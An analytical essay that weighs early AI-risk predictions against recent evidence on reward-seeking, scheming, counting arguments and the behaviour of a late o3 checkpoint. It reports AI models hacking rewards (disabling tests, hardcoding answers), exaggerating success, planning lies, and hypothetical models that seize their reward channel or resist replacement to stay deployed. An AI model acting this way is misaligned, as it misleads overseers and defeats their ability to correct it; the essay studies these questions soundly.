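This is a good argument against inferring what a trained system pursues from the algorithm that trained it. Gwern's stronger claim, that current language models pursue reward, rests largely on their reward hacking, which Turner interprets differently. The network in the example is also shown its payouts, unlike InstructGPT, which was never shown its reward. Coding tasks are closer to the example because they often include unit tests or other strong clues about what the grader will check.

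### Aims that lie close to reward

Alex Mallen thinks that a concentration on reward leaves out other aims that are at least as plausible. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), he considers the path from an action to the finished model: an action earns reward, the reward leads training to reinforce the action, and the reinforced behaviour shapes the model that the company deploys. A model that aimed at any point on this path would do well in training. Mallen calls such models fitness-seekers. (A fixed habit such as writing test answers into a program doesn't count, because it involves no aim at doing well in training.)

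The familiar reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. A second possibility is a model in which each action aims only at its own reinforcement. Training reinforces the action at step t according to its return,

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where γ says how much later rewards count. Language model training usually gives a single reward at the end. If γ is 1, every action then has the same return, and nothing in the model's behaviour would reveal which of the two aims it had. The difference could still matter for safety, because it is nearly impossible to seize power with one action.

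Mallen is most worried about a model that wants to be the one the company deploys. It would give up reward whenever high reward would get it replaced. This differs from scheming, in which a model wants to be deployed as a means to another goal, such as long-term power. He suspects that training might gradually remove a schemer's other goal, because the model doesn't need it to score well, and leave only the desire to be deployed.

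These distinctions matter for the older argument's last premise, that a capable system would seize control of its reward. A model that expects its reward right after completing one small task has no time to overpower anyone. The danger is greater if the model treats its whole deployment as one long episode, or if it cares about staying in use.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that everyday misbehaviour involves aiming at the grader. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A user can easily get Claude Opus to agree that he dislikes exaggerated claims of success, but can hardly get it to stop making them. A model trying to please the user, or even to please a gullible judge, would adapt, so the behaviour looks more like a habit picked up in training.

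One of the researchers behind the contrastive experiment objected that their models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. nostalgebraist replied that he already accepted this, and that the behaviour a person sees depends on the context. They still disagree about how much of a model's behaviour in ordinary use each explanation covers. Another reader thought the length of a run might matter more than whether anyone was grading it. He had left coding models working for hours on a few hundred tests, and they had disabled 15 of the tests as "impossible" and written the answers to ten others directly into the program.

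### Experiments that could tell them apart

The competing descriptions predict different behaviour in situations that ordinary training seldom produces. The table sets out what each would lead one to expect.

| Situation | Habit from training | Aim to finish the task | Aim at reward now | Aim to be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the grader prefers another coding style | No change | No change | Adopts the style | Adopts it if scores affect deployment |
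| It can get full marks without doing the task | Acts as it did in similar training tasks | Does the task | Takes the marks | Takes them only if this won't get it replaced |
| Developers truthfully offer maximum reward for something that will get it replaced | Acts as it did in similar training tasks | Declines | Accepts | Declines |

The contrastive experiment covers the first row, and its results are evidence that habit alone doesn't explain the late o3 checkpoint. The same kind of experiment could also settle part of the argument with nostalgebraist. Researchers could train Claude Opus on documents saying that graders now penalise exaggerated claims of success. If the model absorbed the documents but kept exaggerating, the exaggeration would be a reflex.

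Some evidence for the second row comes from *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, which describes a simple setup where the prompt asks for one kind of number and a hint shows that the other kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It still did so when the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read, and it sometimes did so after they had said explicitly that following the hint would be misaligned. This looks more like aiming at reward than trying to finish the task, although the model also spent much of its reasoning on what the prompt was really asking for.

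Mallen calls an experiment of the third kind an honest test. Developers would offer a model real control over its own weights and training inside an isolated computer system, then check whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about present reward should accept, even if it knew that its developers would then replace it.

One reader of the toy experiment argued that it was already close to an honest test, since a model that cared about deployment would be unlikely to exploit such an obvious hint. A researcher who had worked with the checkpoint disagreed. He said the model might reasonably expect OpenAI to release it anyway, because companies do release models that misbehave this mildly. The model also sometimes decided the experimenters were bluffing when they said that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, and followed it anyway. The researcher's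 conclusion about what the checkpoint wanted was "we can't tell what it is".

Honest tests therefore depend on the model believing the offer, and contrastive documents on it believing what it has read. Højmark's group is unsure that the documents will keep working on models that can notice someone has altered their beliefs. Redwood Research also warns about using honest tests to choose between models. If developers keep retraining until a model turns down the maximum reward, the resulting model may no longer want the reward, may not believe the offer, or may care more about being deployed.

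## Which early predictions were displaced and which were not

It would be too simple to call the early writers on AI risk right or wrong, partly because it is unclear what goals o3's late checkpoint had, and partly because they made several separate predictions, some of which have fared much worse than others. They expected reinforcement learning to be the main route to general ability, and expected systems trained with it to seek control of their reward. They pictured an advanced system as having one fixed goal. They also doubted reinforcement learning could instil good values, and thought it would be hard to get a machine to understand and act on human values at all.

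### Reinforcement learning as the route to general ability

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for controlling generally intelligent agents. The most famous recent successes in AI at the time were programs that had learned to play games for a score. GPT-3 instead learned languages, facts and some programming by predicting text, and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning later used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. Up to 2023, the prediction was wrong about the systems that came closest to general ability.

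Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work more like a human brain, suggests a way to measure pretraining's contribution in *Foom & Doom 2*. Suppose a prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof. In his partly made-up example, an untrained network would write a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises that to 0.1%, training on preferences raises it to 1%, and training on checkable answers raises it to 30%. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5, or 95%. (Byrnes puts its share at 99%, which his own example doesn't quite reach.)

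This way of counting favours pretraining, because most of the 47 factors cover the move from random characters to readable mathematics. Someone who needs the proof will care more about the last two steps. At a 0.1% success rate, she would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of a correct proof, compared with two at 30%.

Defenders of the prediction can say that it was about where AI would end up, and that imitation only came first. In the discussion of Turner's 2024 memo, one commenter pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, which needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning to get close to the best human players. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning on code then helped a leading language model about as much as two or three times more training computation would, but stressed that this was a wild guess. Developers have since made the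 reinforcement learning stage much larger, which makes the prediction somewhat more plausible again, though the leading assistants still start from a model that learned by predicting text.

### Control of the reward

Two texts from 2022 gave the worry about reward its modern form. The more formal one, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne), describes an agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose its operators send a large reward whenever a room is clean. The agent could conclude that its goal is a clean room or that its goal is the arrival of the reward. Both explanations fit every reward the operators have sent, so nothing in the agent's experience can refute the second.

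The agent's best plan depends on which explanation is true. Say it gives the second a 10% chance, and that honest cleaning achieves 90% of the possible score under either. If it can keep cleaning and also take over the channel that delivers the reward, it still gets 90% under the first explanation and gets the full score under the second, so its expected score rises from 90% to 91%. It could also run a small test by interfering with the signal once. The number it received would follow the signal rather than the state of the room, which fits only the second explanation.

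In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent plans ahead and learns its goal from reward, so it does not cover a model that only predicts text. They also discuss imitation learning as one way to avoid the problem, although they have concerns about it.

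The other text is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect that people will fail to align a powerful AI on the first try that matters, though Yudkowsky thinks they could succeed with a century and unlimited retries. He warned that a powerful enough system optimizing its reward would kill everyone to keep control of it. But he also wrote that training on even a very simple and exact objective does not produce a system that pursues that objective. His example was human evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. *AGI Ruin* therefore supports the last premise of the older argument, that a reward maximizer would seize its reward, but undermines the third, that training on reward produces a reward maximizer.

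In March 2024, Turner wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximize reward. He also objected to a popular illustration, an OpenAI program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles for points, because training had directly reinforced the circling. People worried about future systems expect them to pursue the reward signal without having been reinforced for doing so. Turner said the best opposing argument he knew was that human brains learn partly by reinforcement and people often care about something close to their own reward.

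The o3 results make Turner's claim about the record harder to maintain, since a late checkpoint acted on what it believed its grader wanted. They don't show a system trying to take control of its reward, and in the experiment Turner cites, models very rarely edited their reward function. Cohen and colleagues could reply that their prediction is about agents capable enough to succeed. A weaker agent that expected people to stop it would have good reason to keep doing its assigned task. This reply is fair, but it means that good behaviour by present systems can't count against the prediction.

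### One fixed goal

Early writers often pictured an advanced AI as a powerful search for whatever action scored highest on some written objective. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated this with the film *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk, which Barnett (2023) quotes at length in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even if it is already 99% sure that the cauldron is full, it will fetch another bucket to become 99.9% sure, because a wet floor doesn't lower its score.

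Soares divided the work into finding the right objective function and connecting it properly to what he called a "sorta-argmax process", which picks roughly the best-scoring action. Language models have no separate slot for such a function. A base model will write for characters with opposite aims, and what an assistant pursues depends a good deal on its prompt. Training does make some preferences more stable, as when Claude's dislike of certain tasks affected even a coin flip in the user's message, but the model is still far from maximizing a single objective, as the broom in Soares's example does.

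The prediction has two reasonable defences. First, Soares was partly forecasting what engineers would build and partly describing how they should build a safe system, with an objective they could inspect. Second, a system could be dangerous without having a single goal. One that cared equally about profits, tidy code and its own survival would be no safer than one that cared only about profits, unless some of its aims concerned people. Ngo and colleagues allow for a model with several goals, some of them good, which might conflict in new situations as human drives do.

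### Reinforcement learning as a way to instil values

Turner considers Bostrom's 2014 remark that reinforcement learning looked unpromising the clearest failure among these predictions. He writes that GPT-4 as we know it would not exist without RLHF, and that this reasoning led Bostrom to dismiss what became the best tool for aligning AI systems. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner explains why a reward need not express what its designer values. A trainer might give a dog a treat for lifting its front paws slightly off the ground because this helps it learn to stand up, not because the trainer cares about the height of its paws. If reward works this way on a network, developers can use a crude reward to teach good behaviour, as long as they don't leave the model to pursue the reward itself.

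One of Turner's commenters thought this unfair to Bostrom. In 2014, reinforcement learning normally meant a program acting by itself in an environment, with a reward calculated from what happened there, whereas in RLHF people compare pieces of text. The commenter thought direct preference optimization was closer to ordinary learning from examples, except that choosing between two answers supplies only about one bit of information, much less than writing one. Since direct preference optimization works without reinforcement learning, the success of assistants may owe more to human judgment than to the method Bostrom criticised.

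Human judgment can be fooled. Ngo and colleagues describe an early case in which people trained a simulated robot to grab a ball, approving or disapproving of what they saw. The robot learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Bostrom had also tied the failure he predicted to systems becoming more intelligent, and a more intelligent system could find deceptions that are much harder to spot. His prediction was wrong about the assistants of 2022 to 2024, but nobody has tested it on a system that can reliably fool its raters.

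### Whether understanding human values was the obstacle

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay began a long dispute over what MIRI had predicted. He starts from Yudkowsky's story of a person whose mother is trapped in a building. The person wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish didn't specify that she should survive unhurt, and any wish short enough to write down will leave out a great deal. MIRI researchers used the term "value identification" for the task of supplying everything else, which means finding a function that measures how good any outcome is, accurately enough for a machine to optimize it safely. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

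Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to being such a function because it gives its judgments when asked, and they are nearly as good as an average person's. A programmer who needs a value function could therefore write a line of code that asks the model how good an outcome is. This would not work with an AI that understood our values perfectly but lied about them or said nothing. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI expected advanced AI to remain ignorant of human values. He concludes that MIRI had expected two hard problems, describing human values and getting an AI to care about them, and that the first had turned out to be easier than expected.

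Yudkowsky replied, in the discussion of Barnett's essay, that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because every detail has to get into the AI's preferences, and putting it into the AI's knowledge does not achieve that. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might improve one part, though bad bearings were never the reason the machine failed. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim the essay had explicitly disowned.

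Soares responded more closely to the point about access. He thought the hard part of describing values was picking out concepts that remain good under very strong optimization, and that a model could answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person without doing this. Barnett replied that if ordinary people can pick out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares denied that people can do it directly. He thought careful people could at best do it indirectly, by building a process that works out what they would want after long reflection. He also estimated that choosing what to optimize was less than a fifth of the problem.

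The experiments on overoptimization support Soares here, because a language model that scores outcomes for another system is in effect a reward model. GPT-4's judgment would probably have stayed reliable under more optimization than a smaller model's, but its success on ordinary questions doesn't show how much optimization would be safe.

The historical record gives Barnett some support. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, machines would understand instructions too late for it to help. But Bensinger's concession is about timing, and it doesn't show that he or Yudkowsky thought understanding language was the main difficulty.

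Yudkowsky saw the central role of language models as a small reason for hope, because an AI that reasons in sentences might be easier to inspect. He thought the opacity of deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism. Both points apply to the study of o3. Researchers learned a great deal by reading the model's reasoning but could not determine its final goals from it.

The checkpoint that planned a lie just after recalling the leadership's demand for honesty illustrates, better than anything in the 2023 debate, how a model can know what is right without caring about it. Barnett never claimed that such a model would obey, so the example doesn't refute him, but it does show why his opponents were little reassured by a model that can tell us what is right.

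### Turner's memo and the counting argument

In his memo, Turner also disputed a newer worry, that AIs will scheme by behaving well in training so that they can pursue their own aims later. He saw almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light RLHF would produce a schemer. He still worried that people would turn models into agents and give them large projects, that competition would push companies to automate important decisions, that states would misuse AI, and that power would become concentrated among those who owned AI.

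His main target was a counting argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming. A model that honestly does what training rewards needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until training ends. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to find a schemer.

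Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything general. They used the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of the 100 million possible pairs. A rule that fits the sample can give any of about 20,000 possible sums for each remaining pair, so almost every such rule is useless. One picked at random would get an unseen sum right about once in 20,000 attempts. Yet networks trained on this task learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

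The counting goes wrong because training adjusts a network's weights rather than picking at random from a list of rules, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to scheme, each produced by one setting of the weights, and a single honest rule produced by 10,000 settings. Scheming rules outnumber honest ones by 1,000 to one, but a random choice among these settings gives an honest model 91% of the time. Different numbers could just as easily favour the schemers, and Turner stresses that nobody knows how to estimate the real numbers for a large network.

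Evan Hubinger, whose work on conditioning predictors appeared earlier, agreed that it is invalid to count rules. According to Turner, he said that his arguments had always counted settings of the network's weights or relied on the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's probability for every extra bit of its length. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe then gets about a thousandth of the probability. But if a million goals of that length would all lead to scheming, together they are nearly a thousand times as probable as the simpler goal. So the argument can still hold even if simpler goals are favored.

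Turner was not persuaded by Hubinger's reply. Hubinger had agreed that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to make such arguments effectively, and Turner thought the Solomonoff prior had nothing to do with neural networks. Turner is right that neither version of the argument gives a usable probability. But Hubinger's reply was at least partly consistent with an earlier talk, in which he said that by the space of models he usually meant either the weights or the behaviour on all inputs, and that he took the two to be fairly close.

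Turner concluded that without the counting argument the probability of scheming "plummets substantially". That is true only for someone whose estimate relied on the argument, because showing that an argument is bad doesn't show that its conclusion is false. One reader accepted the memo's main point but still put the chance of a schemer at about 5%, which they found hardly reassuring.

A commenter also asked about a kind of training the memo had left out. Developers might train a model with deep step-by-step reasoning for an extremely long time, rewarding it for results in many rich environments, until it learned to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. The commenter added that many people who worry about scheming think this is probably the best way to build a powerful general AI. Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He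 thought it was more dangerous than pretraining a language model, but not that it would obviously end in disaster.

That exchange matters more now than the counting dispute. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later in 2024, and training on checked results has since grown in the direction the commenter described, though o3 still wrote out much of its reasoning in readable words. Turner's memo may be entirely right about pretraining with light RLHF and still be mostly irrelevant to systems trained on checked results.

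### The risk restated for language models

Some researchers had already rebuilt the argument so that it didn't depend on training an agent from scratch. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a model on a wide range of computer tasks and rewards it according to human judgments. She argued that the model would come to understand how people scored it and would learn to do whatever scored best, including deceiving them when that scored better. She thought this path would probably lead to an AI takeover without specific countermeasures. The model could start out as a text predictor, because in her argument the danger came from the later training.

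Ngo and colleagues adopted her term *situational awareness*, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it acts. Test questions about a model's own architecture and training gave inconclusive results in 2022, but an early version of GPT-4 later answered 85% of them correctly. This score doesn't show that the model used such knowledge unprompted, and they treat it only as a step toward doing so.

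"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" gives three ways training could reward a bad goal. The reward may be consistently wrong, as when raters with false beliefs reward a model for being convincing. A goal may happen to go along with success on many tasks, as gathering resources often does. Or the model may pursue the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number its supervisor records. This can happen even if the reward function has no flaw, because a model that tampers with the record can get a high score under any function. This third possibility is the old prediction about control of the reward, and the other two could be dangerous even if the model has no interest in reward.

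The next step in the argument is that a bad goal might survive further training. Suppose a model wants to gather resources but is rewarded for following instructions. If it cares only about the present task, it will grab resources and score badly, and training will change it. But a model that cares about the long run and knows it is in training will follow instructions to avoid being changed. Training then reinforces the goal that led it to behave well. After deployment, when good behaviour no longer helps it, the model can act differently.

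This restatement assumes far more than light RLHF. Ngo and colleagues describe a system well beyond those of their time, trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and they expect broad, long-term goals to become more likely if developers train models on ambitious projects such as running an organisation. The restatement therefore conflicts with Turner's memo less directly than it first appears to. The o3 results support the early part of the account, in which a model uses its beliefs about its grader, but they don't establish the later part, in which it acquires a lasting goal and hides it.

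### Why Byrnes exempts present models

Byrnes accepts much of the optimistic case about language models but still expects the old problem to return. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes assistants' good behaviour to a peculiarity of pretraining. When a model sees that the next letter in a text is "a", it learns to write "a" in that position, so observing something and learning to do it are the same process. But a person who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream, and joins the queue only if she wants some or wants to fit in. Byrnes thinks a future AI that learned more as brains do would gain knowledge from watching people but none of their kindness.

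Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: kindness that would last, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and nonsense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining produces these in shares of 57%, 3% and 40%. Preference training removes most of the third kind, but raters can't distinguish the first two, so both grow in proportion, to about 95% and 5%. Training on checkable results then selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to increase the share of the second kind. He cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. The late o3 checkpoint fits this expectation, although subsequent safety training greatly reduced its misbehaviour on one test.

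He most fears a kind of system that nobody has built. It would learn all its skills by reinforcement and planning, without imitating human text, and its reward function would be computer code. Code specifies only what the programmer wrote, so he expects serious problems like those in the stories of the enchanted broom and the genie, where instructions are carried out literally and not as intended. If a programmer tried to solve this by having a language model judge the results, the system would be rewarded for finding answers that fool the judge.

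Byrnes's argument shows that evidence from Claude or ChatGPT may not apply to a very different kind of AI. It doesn't establish whether anyone will build such an AI. His confidence that this AI would lack any concern for people depends on nobody finding a reward that produces that concern. He is working on finding one, and he thinks the problem is hard but probably soluble.

### How the predictions stand

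The table separates the two halves of the last prediction, because the evidence on them differs.

| Prediction | Standing in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning is the main route to general ability | Displaced, then partly revived | General ability first came from predicting text, but reinforcement learning now does much more of the work |
| Systems trained on reward seek control of it by default | Partly revived | A late o3 checkpoint served its grader, but attempts to take over the reward itself remain rare |
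| An advanced system has one fixed goal | Weakened | Assistants have some stable preferences, but nothing like a single objective that they maximize |
| Reinforcement learning is unpromising for instilling values | Displaced for the first assistants, untested for much more capable systems | RLHF made models far more helpful, but raters can only reward what they are able to judge |
| Describing human values in a usable form is a central obstacle | Displaced for ordinary judgments, untested under strong optimization | GPT-4 could judge everyday cases about as well as people, but reward models can fail when a system optimizes against them |
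| Getting a powerful AI to act on human values is a central obstacle | Untested | Present models can know what people want and still do something else, but none is as powerful as the prediction assumes |
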